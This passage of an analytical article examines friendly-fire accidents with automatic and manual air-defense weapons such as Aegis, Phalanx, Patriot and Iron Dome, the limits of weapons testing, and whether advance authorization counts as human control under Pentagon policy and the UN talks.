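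*Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, develops that reply by tracing both Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write the requirements first and then build the system in fixed stages, so users can't try it until near the end, when changes are expensive. In the article, Hawley says an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

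That explanation accounts better for faults that every crew inherits than for why one crew shoots and another doesn't. The IFF problem was not limited to Gettysburg, and the Navy told reporters that more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, but Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down an American jet. The shared fault made such a mistake more likely everywhere, but the seven days out of 45, the strike plan that the crew didn't understand and the change of watch were specific to Gettysburg.

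### Do people or computers make more of these mistakes?

Human decisions killed far more people than automatic fire did, but that difference comes mostly from one airliner. The captain of Vincennes gave an order that killed 290 people. The Patriot shootdowns killed three, two of them possibly on a lieutenant's decision, and Jarrett's burst killed nobody. If the Patriot false track had led an interceptor to a passenger aircraft, the totals would be quite different.

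A fair comparison also needs the number of correct engagements, but such counts are scarce. Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 52 percent. Hawley also describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He doesn't say how many of the 11 were automatic.

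The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Air Force Times. Business Insider mentions one other serious misidentification in the campaign, when a German warship targeted an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024 and a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching the drone. Mistakes seem to have been much rarer in this campaign than with Patriot in the 2003 war. But the public record doesn't show which Aegis setting was used in those engagements, so the lower rate can't be credited to human control. Crews also had more time, on average, to respond to Houthi attacks than Patriot crews had to respond to ballistic missiles.

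Such a count also leaves out the people who die when a weapon doesn't fire. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that the Patriot battery there failed to intercept it because a timing error in its software grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had written a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. On Stark and Hanit, 41 sailors died with defenses in stand-by or switched off.

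Automatic and human errors differ in how they spread. A bad rule or false classification affects every battery or ship with the same software and produces the same shot each time the same track appears. Investigators can find the fault and correct it everywhere, as the Navy has been doing with its IFF software. A crew's mistake depends more on who was on watch, how tired they were and how well they knew the other ships. After 2003, the Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like the two shootdowns. It has had less success keeping crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", the problem Major General Michael Vane put to Hawley's laboratory in 2004.

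## What have tests and exercises revealed?

An Aegis crew tests its doctrine statements in the operating area by activating them with the Fire Inhibit Switch set to red, which prevents missile launches. Scharre writes that the ship sails this way for some time so the crew can see how the statements respond to local conditions. If an ordinary aircraft meets all the conditions of an Auto-Special statement, the crew knows it has to change the statement.

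Suppose a ship using the invented statement from the Aegis example patrols near an oil field. Every morning a survey plane passes within 2 km of the ship at 140 m/s and an altitude of 600 m, without answering IFF challenges. The plane meets all five of the statement's conditions. The crew would discover this on the first morning and could write an identification rule for the plane or raise the minimum speed to 150 m/s. They would then have to check the new version, because a change that excludes the plane might also exclude a slow cruise missile.

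Local testing also matters because radar performance varies from sea to sea. Temperature, humidity and wind bend or absorb radar waves. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* cites data from 20 live-fire exercises in which such conditions changed the Aegis radar's detection range by a factor of three to four. A missile that the radar tracks firmly at 25 km in one place might get within 7 km in another before the radar has a firm track.

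The Navy learned this in 2016, when missiles from Yemen threatened its ships in the Red Sea. SMWDC, its tactical training center for surface ships, said afterward that the best knowledge of these effects had until then come from computer simulations and from exercises off Virginia and southern California, where conditions are easier. The Navy then revised its Aegis and radar doctrine. Filipoff asks what else the Navy doesn't know about the Baltic or the South China Sea.

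A test with the weapons off can miss some dangers. It normally takes place in peacetime, and Scharre points out that war changes what is in the sky. Friendly jets come back late, damaged or from an unexpected direction, and an airliner may take off into a gunfight, as Iran Air 655 did. The test also involves no missile in flight. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the computer had a false track and the interceptor then hit a real jet. A similar test might have exposed the false track, but not the danger to a jet nearby. Because the key stays on red, the crew also gets no practice in deciding when to turn it.

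### Thirty clean trials

Even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If a rule fires wrongly with probability p in each trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a wrong shot is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a wrong shot | Highest true rate still compatible | Wrong shots per 1,000 encounters at that rate |
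|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If no failures occur in a series of trials, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

Patriot's record shows how many trials a commander might want. Scharre reports that more than 60 batteries took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in its opening phase. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. To rule out a rate that high before the war at the same level of confidence, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a wrong shot.

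An Aegis crew can collect trials easily, because every aircraft that flies past counts as one. Near a busy air route, it might watch 3,000 aircraft in a few weeks, but most would be airliners doing much the same thing. If only 30 were military aircraft without a valid identity, the crew would have just 30 trials of the case it should worry about most. A survey plane that passes on 30 mornings also counts as closer to one trial than 30.

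### Five accidents in exercises

Live-fire exercises test the crew and the weapon as well as the rules, and people have died in some of them. The table lists the mode the weapon was in during each of five well-known accidents, as far as the evidence shows.

| Ship and year | What happened | Mode | Evidence for the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Antrim, 1983 | Wreckage of a drone hit by Phalanx killed a civilian aboard | Not established | Popular histories don't name it |
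| USS El Paso, 1989 | Phalanx rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima | Probably automatic | Inferred from popular histories |
| USS Saratoga, 1992 | Two missiles killed five sailors on a Turkish destroyer | Manual | Navy court of inquiry |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Phalanx shot down an American A-6, whose crew survived | Reportedly manual | Popular accounts, and an official finding of human error |
| USS Chancellorsville, 2013 | A target drone hit the ship | Not established | The Pentagon's public report confirms only the impact |

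The accounts of Antrim and El Paso come from popular histories of Phalanx, which are weaker evidence than an inquiry. In both accounts, the gun hit its intended drone. Antrim's drone was so close that wreckage skipped off the water into the ship and started a fire. The Navy requires Phalanx to stop missiles at least 210 m away because of this danger. Once a target is that close, the choice between automatic and manual mode does little to reduce the risk from debris.

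El Paso's Phalanx hit its drone, then fired again as the drone fell toward the sea. Some of those rounds struck the bridge of Iwo Jima. It seems likely that the gun was in automatic mode, because a second burst at a falling wreck is what one would expect if the system, rather than an operator, was determining whether the target had been destroyed. As with Jarrett's burst at Missouri's chaff sixteen months later, the danger was to whatever lay along the line of fire.

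In June 1996, 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri's gun hit an American A-6 attack jet instead of the target the jet was towing. The jet was flying past the ship at 340 knots and 700 feet. According to TWZ, the crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find the target behind it and open fire. Officials initially blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but later found human error. According to popular accounts, the gun was under manual control and an officer gave the order to fire while the jet was still in range.

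American officials said the jet was towing the target about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind it, while a Japanese defense official said 100 m. At 340 knots, a jet flying over the ship would be within 1.5 km of the gun for about 17 seconds. A target on a 4 km cable would come into range some six seconds after the jet had left, so an officer who gave the order to fire ten seconds early would have hit the jet. With a 100 m cable, the target would trail the jet by only about half a second, leaving no safe moment to fire. The American figure is more plausible for an exercise with live ammunition.

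Even in AAW manual mode, Phalanx picks a target, aims at it and recommends firing, so Yūgiri's crew may have approved a target that the gun had already picked.

### Saratoga and the words "arm and tune"

Saratoga's accident has the fullest record of the five. Naval Safety Command reconstructs it almost minute by minute from the court of inquiry. On the night of October 1, 1992, the carrier was in the Mediterranean for a NATO exercise, with a new phase due to start at midnight. The officer in charge of its combat center decided at short notice to simulate a Sea Sparrow missile attack on three "enemy" ships about three miles away, including the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. The Sea Sparrow is a short-range missile that carriers use for their own defense.

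The officer didn't make sure that everyone knew it was a drill. Around 11:30 p.m., a supervisor woke two missile launcher operators who were sleeping in their workspace. Another sailor took over the targeting console in the combat center at 11:45, had no headset for several minutes, and heard nobody say "exercise".

At 11:53 he asked permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. He and the launcher crew had learned that this phrase meant a real engagement. The tactical action officer and the ship's weapons coordinator, who passed the permission along, didn't know that. One of the launcher crew asked, "Is this the real thing?" The sailor at the console said yes, without checking. A few minutes after midnight, the tactical action officer gave what he thought was a simulated order to fire. The launcher's operator pressed the button, and 17 seconds later two missiles exploded on Muavenet's bridge,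 killing the captain and others.

People took every step in this engagement by hand, and the launcher had a hardware safety much like the Fire Inhibit Switch. The safety didn't help, because the sailor who moved the switches to "arm" also believed the attack was real. The launcher crew could not identify the ships themselves, and the only person in the combat center they could speak to was the sailor at the console. Requiring several people to act adds little safety if they all rely on one person who is mistaken.

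The court recommended standard phrases, a checklist for drills without firing, and equipment that would let the officers in the combat center stop a shot. Although the system was supposedly manual, these officers lacked the kind of veto that supervisors of an automatic weapon are supposed to have.

In the Chancellorsville accident, by contrast, the ship's weapons did not stop an incoming target. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* confirms that a BQM-74E target drone struck the cruiser while the Navy was testing a new version of Aegis. Repairs delayed the next round of tests by about six months. The report gives neither the cause nor the setting of any weapon. Exercises are unusually hard for crews, because they expect a target to fly at them and may have orders to let it pass.

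### What the Pentagon's testers don't know

The Navy can't safely rehearse a full attack on a crewed ship, as a drone strike on one has shown. For the most dangerous tests it uses a retired destroyer, the former USS Paul F. Foster, with nobody aboard. Live firings are also too expensive to cover the range of missiles and situations a ship might face, according to DOT&E. The Navy therefore fires a few live shots, uses the results to check a computer model, and runs the model for the rest.

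That method depends on the few live shots taking place. In early 2025 the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, which had already deployed, was due to fire at several kinds of targets that imitate antiship missiles. DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that unplanned maintenance prevented the firings and that the Navy had not rescheduled them. Without the firings, the Navy can't validate the model of the ship's defenses.

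The Ship Self-Defense System, which Ford carries, has larger testing gaps on some older ships. In 2017 DOT&E told Congress that the Navy was sending dock landing ships to sea with "unknown self-defense capabilities". Seven years later, according to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*, the Navy had still not run or scheduled eight of the nine test events planned for the version on those ships.

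The newest public results on Aegis are in the *Aegis Modernization Program* chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E found insufficient data to judge the effectiveness of either current software family, Baseline 9 or Baseline 10. It has assessed one Baseline 9 version, but that assessment is classified. The Navy expects to finish testing Baseline 9 in fiscal 2027 and Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028, five years after it received the first ship with Baseline 10.

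Publicly reported tests have repeatedly revealed unreliable hardware and unstable software in the main radar of older Aegis ships and in the system's displays. DOT&E rated the one version it had assessed as "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. In March 2025 the cruiser USS Chosin and a destroyer practiced tracking targets together. The test exposed problems in Aegis and in the network that shares radar data between ships, but mechanical and electrical faults aboard Chosin cut it short.

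Aegis crews have shot down many missiles and drones in the Red Sea, and "insufficient data" doesn't mean that the system fails. But display faults matter especially for automatic fire, because the person meant to stop a bad shot has to recognize it before it is fired. On Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but the screens didn't make it obvious.

The test evidence on SeaRAM is thinner and older. DOT&E's *CIWS* explains that SeaRAM had no approved requirements to test against because the Navy never made it a formal acquisition program. The testers wanted trials to check that a destroyer's other weapons don't interfere with SeaRAM. Such interference is hard to find by testing each weapon separately. The worry was reasonable, because on ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, the software that schedules engagements could interfere with the infrared guidance of the missile that SeaRAM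 fires, and DOT&E called for a correction.

A lack of suitable targets also limits the tests. The Navy failed to develop one that imitates a missile with a supersonic final stage, so DOT&E could not assess SeaRAM against such missiles. Filipoff reports that the Navy launched its main supersonic sea-skimming target fewer than 50 times in the ten years after acquiring it in 2005. Filipoff also cites an admiral who said that the Navy's East Coast ships had not destroyed a supersonic target for nearly 13 years before 2016. Even if the fleet had stopped all of 50 such targets, the true failure rate could still have been nearly 6 percent.

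None of these public reports shows how often a system would fire on a friendly aircraft, though the classified ones may. DOT&E's central measure for ship defense is the probability of stopping every missile in a raid. A ship can raise that probability by firing sooner and on weaker evidence, but doing so makes wrong shots more likely. A system could therefore pass its most important test while becoming more dangerous to friendly pilots.

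DOT&E identified defects in Ford's combat system in 2022, and according to the latest report the corrections "still remain largely unfunded". The Navy expects to retire its uncrewed test ship in fiscal 2029 and has not chosen a replacement. In January 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, urged the Navy to decide whether to keep the ability to test with an uncrewed ship. The Navy only partly agreed.

### Is the Aegis community unusually safe?

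Scharre argues that people can compensate for some of what testing misses. He places Aegis crews among what sociologists call high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous equipment with very few accidents. Their members train hard, expect failure and learn from near misses. He cites the Navy's submarine force as a model. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then began a program to strictly inspect every part that keeps a submarine safe. As of 2003, no submarine certified under the program had sunk.

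In Aegis's favor, Scharre cites the care he saw at Dahlgren and the absence of anything like the Vincennes shootdown in nearly thirty years. Hawley, who investigated the Patriot shootdowns for the Army, largely agreed, telling him that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes and spent heavily on preventing one. Aegis crews also use their system at sea every day, so they learn how good they really are.

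Hawley thinks the Army has no such protection. Patriot crews train in what he calls a "sham environment", where the problems are easy enough that nearly everyone passes. Commanders have little reason to make the training harder, because the Army judges them partly on how many trained crews they have ready. The Army's inquiry after 2003 criticized training that relied on "rote drills". Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met something unfamiliar.

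Patriot's problems had also appeared in exercises before the war. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, quotes a Pentagon panel that found Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in "many training exercises". In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, and in earlier tests the software had mistaken aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Both faults contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. By Scharre's account, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved that shot. A high-reliability organization would have treated the exercise results as near misses, but the Army did not fix the faults.

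The comparison with submarines makes Aegis's record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. A submarine risks sinking every time it dives, so decades without a loss are strong evidence that the inspections work. Aegis ships spend most of their time with automatic fire off. Galluch was content to sail for months with no active doctrine, and days when the system can't fire by itself don't test whether it would fire wrongly. Thirty quiet years are therefore good evidence of the Navy's caution in switching automatic fire on, but much weaker evidence of how the system behaves once it is on. Scharre partly concedes this by limiting the claim to peacetime.

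In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 1*, Filipoff doubts that the Navy's training was much better than the Army's, arguing that for most of a generation Navy exercises were scripted and the opponents were meant to lose. Crews practiced one skill at a time, such as air defense or hunting submarines, although a real attack would demand several at once. The intelligence director of the Pacific Fleet wrote that officers playing the enemy had learned to hold back, and that one team thought its duties included not annoying the admiral. A Navy lieutenant complained that ships designed their own drills and could hide their weaknesses, so inspections measured a crew's ability "to stage-manage a show".

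Inspections can miss basic gaps in procedure, as they did on the carrier Saratoga. Before the ship sailed, inspectors gave its combat center above-average grades, and one ranked it first among all the carriers he had examined. Yet the center had no standard wording for firing a missile and no checklist for simulating a launch.

Filipoff and Scharre can both be right, because Scharre is judging whether crews avoid accidents and Filipoff whether they could beat a capable enemy. A fleet may have few accidents because its exercises are mostly easy and predictable. But automatic fire is meant for the hardest situation a crew will face, with many missiles, failing equipment and friendly aircraft close by. If crews have seldom practiced that, their good record elsewhere is weak evidence of how they will handle it.

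The Navy has tried to make training harder. As commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral Scott Swift introduced Fleet Problems, large exercises that last several days and have an opponent who can do real damage. He had first hoped to change the normal training schedule, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Problems Offer Opportunities* (2018), changing any part of it disrupted the others. SMWDC (2023) counts 38 advanced tactical exercises since 2016, involving 204 ships, and a separate series of live firings involving 144 ships.

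Those figures show that Filipoff's account of 2018 is partly out of date. They don't show how often a crew lost, whether friendly aircraft flew among the targets, or whether anyone used Auto-Special. A better program also doesn't help a ship that misses it, as the shortened group exercise before Gettysburg's deployment showed. A useful exercise for automatic fire, which the crew could run with the key on red, would send jets with faulty IFF back to the carrier in the middle of a simulated raid, without warning the crew, and count how many the active doctrine would have shot down.

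## Does authorization in advance count as human control?

A captain who activates a doctrine statement authorizes fire at a class of targets. The computer later finds a member of that class and fires at it. Has a person decided to use force against that particular missile or aircraft?

Standing orders to a human subordinate are more clearly a form of human control than an automatic mode is. If a captain tells the tactical action officer (TAO) to shoot down any low, fast aircraft within 25 km, the TAO still looks at each one and can hold fire or call the captain. Auto-Special carries out much the same order, but nobody has to look at the individual aircraft before the missile is launched.

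An advance decision covers a target only as far as the rule matches what the captain wanted, so the answer can differ from one target to the next. When Aegis fires at an antiship missile under the invented statement, the captain has decided to shoot down that missile in any ordinary sense, even if the order came an hour earlier. When it fires at a friendly fighter with a failed IFF, the target meets every condition the captain approved, but the captain never wanted to shoot at friendly pilots. The captain accepted some risk of killing one, which is different from deciding to kill this one.

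### The case for advance consent

Galluch, the Aegis training commander, considered switching on automatic fire a conscious decision to fire a weapon. The preparation supports his view, because a crew that spends months writing and testing a statement has thought about its possible targets for far longer than an officer who has 15 seconds to judge a track.

Navy rules also make the captain accountable for an automatic shot, but that doesn't prove the captain controlled it. The captain of USS Fitzgerald, for example, was accountable for a collision that happened while he was asleep.

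David Deptula offers a broader defense in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, argues that people write the software and can build the law of war into it, and that the machine then applies those rules without the fear, hunger or lack of sleep that distort human judgment. He counts Phalanx among the systems that show automatic defense works, and opposes treaty limits because, he says, Russia and China would ignore them.

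If automatic weapons hit fewer wrong targets, that would be a good reason to use them, whether or not a person had decided on each shot. The combat record is mixed on whether they do. The computer on USS Vincennes recorded the airliner's altitude correctly when the crew had it wrong, but a computer on USS Gettysburg would have worked from the same faulty IFF data as the captain.

Two of Deptula's points don't carry over to ships. An uncrewed aircraft can circle and watch a target before it fires, but a ship may have only 25 seconds. Deptula also reasons that a weapon able to select targets is by definition not indiscriminate, but such a weapon can select the wrong target, as USS Jarrett's Phalanx did in 1991 when it targeted a cloud of chaff.

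### The case against

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defense have changed what militaries consider a proper human role. They call the result an "emerging norm", an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behavior although policymakers rarely state it. Specialists noticed that the human role was shrinking, and militaries adjusted some tactics without reconsidering the trend. Bode and Watts cite a count of at least 89 militaries that use air defense systems. If these militaries' practice sets the standard, diplomats who try to write a stricter one will be working against it.

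Bode and Watts care most about what a person can do when the weapon is used, and less about control at earlier stages such as design. A captain's decision to switch on automatic mode falls between these two stages. The captain makes it years after the system was designed and takes account of local conditions, but may make it hours before a target appears.

Bode and Watts require that a person be able to question the computer's choice. Applied strictly, this would rule out automatic fire at a missile that gives 25 seconds' warning. A captain could reply that individual approval often fails the same test, as it did when an Iron Dome officer approved launches against machine-gun fire in 2018. Bode and Watts would agree, since such approvals are their main complaint. The two sides therefore disagree less about the value of a hurried approval than about the remedy. Bode and Watts want legal limits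 on how much of the decision machines may take over, while a captain facing supersonic missiles would rather work on better rules beforehand.

Their claim about the norm is hard to test because the understanding they describe is mostly unspoken. In the United States, however, part of it is written policy.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on January 25, 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order on June 8, which suggests a deadline in early September. No replacement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version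 is probably still in force.

Under that version, most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and similar approval before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets" and are used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". To be exempt, they must defend an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

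Auto-Special and Phalanx in automatic mode closely fit this description when they protect a crewed ship from missiles. An Auto-Special statement that extended to 150 km would be hard to call "local defense". Both systems are older than the directive, so the exemption matters mostly for new and modified versions.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and it must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

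A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. The usual argument for automatic fire is that a crew will die without it, so a looser rule for ships with nobody aboard is hard to justify on that ground. The looser rule does fit the trend Bode and Watts describe.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and fire at them without further action by an operator. It therefore treats activating a weapon as different from selecting its target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as one example.

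Under those definitions, whether the captain of an Aegis ship selects the targets depends on when the captain turns the key. A captain who turns it to engage four missiles already on the screen has arguably selected a specific group. If the captain turned it an hour earlier, before the missiles appeared, there was no group to select, and the computer chooses the targets.

Even a group of targets that someone selected can change before the weapon reaches it. Just Security gives the example of drones sent against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the commander's choice still covers each tank the drones might find.

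### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would accept some automatic fire at objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be protected again by the time a weapon reaches it. A missile is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time.

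The paper has no separate rule for air defense, but Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to fit its proposal when they fire at missiles and rockets. Small boats are a harder case, because a fishing boat becomes a military target only through its use. Phalanx crews identify boats themselves and fire by hand, so their current practice would probably comply.

A ship's computer, however, has to infer whether a track is a missile from its speed, height and course. The ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. A broad Auto-Special statement near a busy airport could fail that test even if the captain meant it only for missiles. The proposed limit on targets would do little to protect friendly pilots, since their jets are military objects too.

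States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group had to settle whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person chooses the class of targets in advance. The group's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) says that an operator setting the target's parameters "does not exclude the system from the characterization" as an autonomous weapon.

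The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept to that view on the group's last day, September 4, 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but that the weapon is still autonomous if they set only a category and the system decides which objects in it to engage. The Pentagon draws nearly the same distinction.

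He also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A defensive purpose therefore doesn't exempt a weapon. On this reading, a captain's habit of keeping the key on red doesn't exempt it either, because the ship could still fire automatically if someone turned the key.

A weapon can be classed as autonomous and still be allowed. At the same meeting, Turkey said it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorized, "including for self-protection". This is the clearest defense of authorization in advance in the 2026 talks, but it is one country's reading. No other delegation commented on it at that session, though that doesn't show they agreed.

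The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. A week later, delegates discussed it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had secured major last-minute changes and deletions, but it still wanted to negotiate a treaty from the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a position similar to Austria's.

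They didn't get that negotiation. The conference agreed in November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the result could be binding or optional. ThePrint had reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules. For now, the existing law of war and navies' own policies govern their use of automatic modes.

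### Five conditions

Supporters and critics both rely on limits around the weapon, and the limits are much the same.

| Condition | Pentagon directive | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Objects only, for the exempted defensive weapons | ICRC: military objects by nature, never people |
| Area | The area the commander intends | ICRC: effects the user can anticipate and limit |
| Duration | The time the commander intends | ICRC: the same test, which gets harder to meet as conditions change |
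| Ability to intervene | An operator can override the weapon | Bode and Watts: the operator can also question its choice of target |
| Knowledge | Trained operators and controls they can understand | Bode and Watts: people know how the system picks targets and where it is weak |

Critics define human control more strictly. An abort button is enough to give an operator an override, but an operator who can't tell a good shot from a bad one has no reason to press it.

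The next table applies the conditions to the three systems.

| Condition | Auto-Special | Phalanx in automatic | Iron Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Strong if the statement covers only very fast or very low tracks, weak if it covers most unknown aircraft | Weak: it tests motion, and the mount alone probably doesn't check IFF | Strong against rockets, weak against drones |
| Area | Depends on the statement, and may be tens of kilometers | Strong: about 1.5 km | Fairly strong: commanders choose the areas to defend, though interceptors fly beyond them |
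| Duration | Strong in peacetime, unknown in long campaigns | Unknown, and possibly whole watches | Weak: batteries stand ready for months |
| Ability to intervene | A key and an abort button, with seconds to use them | An override, with seconds to use it | An officer normally approves each launch, and crews can destroy an interceptor in flight |
| Knowledge | The captain approves the rules but may not foresee how they interact | Simple rules, mostly the designers' | Senior commanders choose settings whose effects the shift officer may not foresee |

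A weakness in one row can matter less if another row is strong. For example, the statement limited to tracks faster than 800 m/s could stay active for days, while keeping one active that covers most unknown aircraft is defensible only for minutes.

Phalanx's short range makes up for less than it seems to. Suppose aircraft cross the area around a ship at random. The number that pass within a distance r during a time t is proportional to:

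2r × t

The invented Auto-Special statement covers aircraft that will pass within 3 km, a zone 6 km wide. If the crew activates it for a half-hour raid, the width in kilometers times the hours active is 6 × 0.5, or 3. If the crew leaves a Phalanx with a 1.5 km range in automatic for a whole day, the same calculation gives 3 × 24, or 72, so 24 times as many aircraft would pass within the gun's reach. Most would be too slow or on the wrong course to set it off, and pilots try to stay away from warships. But a captain who would never leave Auto-Special on overnight shouldn't assume the gun is safe to leave on just because its range is short.

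Iron Dome depends least on advance authorization because, by the best accounts, an officer decides whether to intercept after the rocket appears. Deptula writes that it also has a "completely autonomous defensive mode", which is consistent with Block's reference to an "automated setting" but doesn't show that crews use it. If they do, the mode is easiest to justify against rockets, since hardly anything else flies like one, and hardest to justify against drones.

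The five conditions apply only to the use of force, so they don't cover Iron Dome's most important advance decision, which is where to let rockets fall. A person in an open field where rockets are allowed to fall is left unprotected.

Knowledge is the only condition that the other four can't make up for, because the captain needs it to judge them. What the captain knows can also go out of date while the rule is still active. A captain who turns the key to green at six in the evening may be right that every friendly aircraft answers IFF, but if the IFF equipment fails at eleven, the computer will keep applying a decision based on a fact that is no longer true. The captain can order the watch to turn the key back to red whenever IFF fails, but Gettysburg's watch team didn't know that its IFF was failing.
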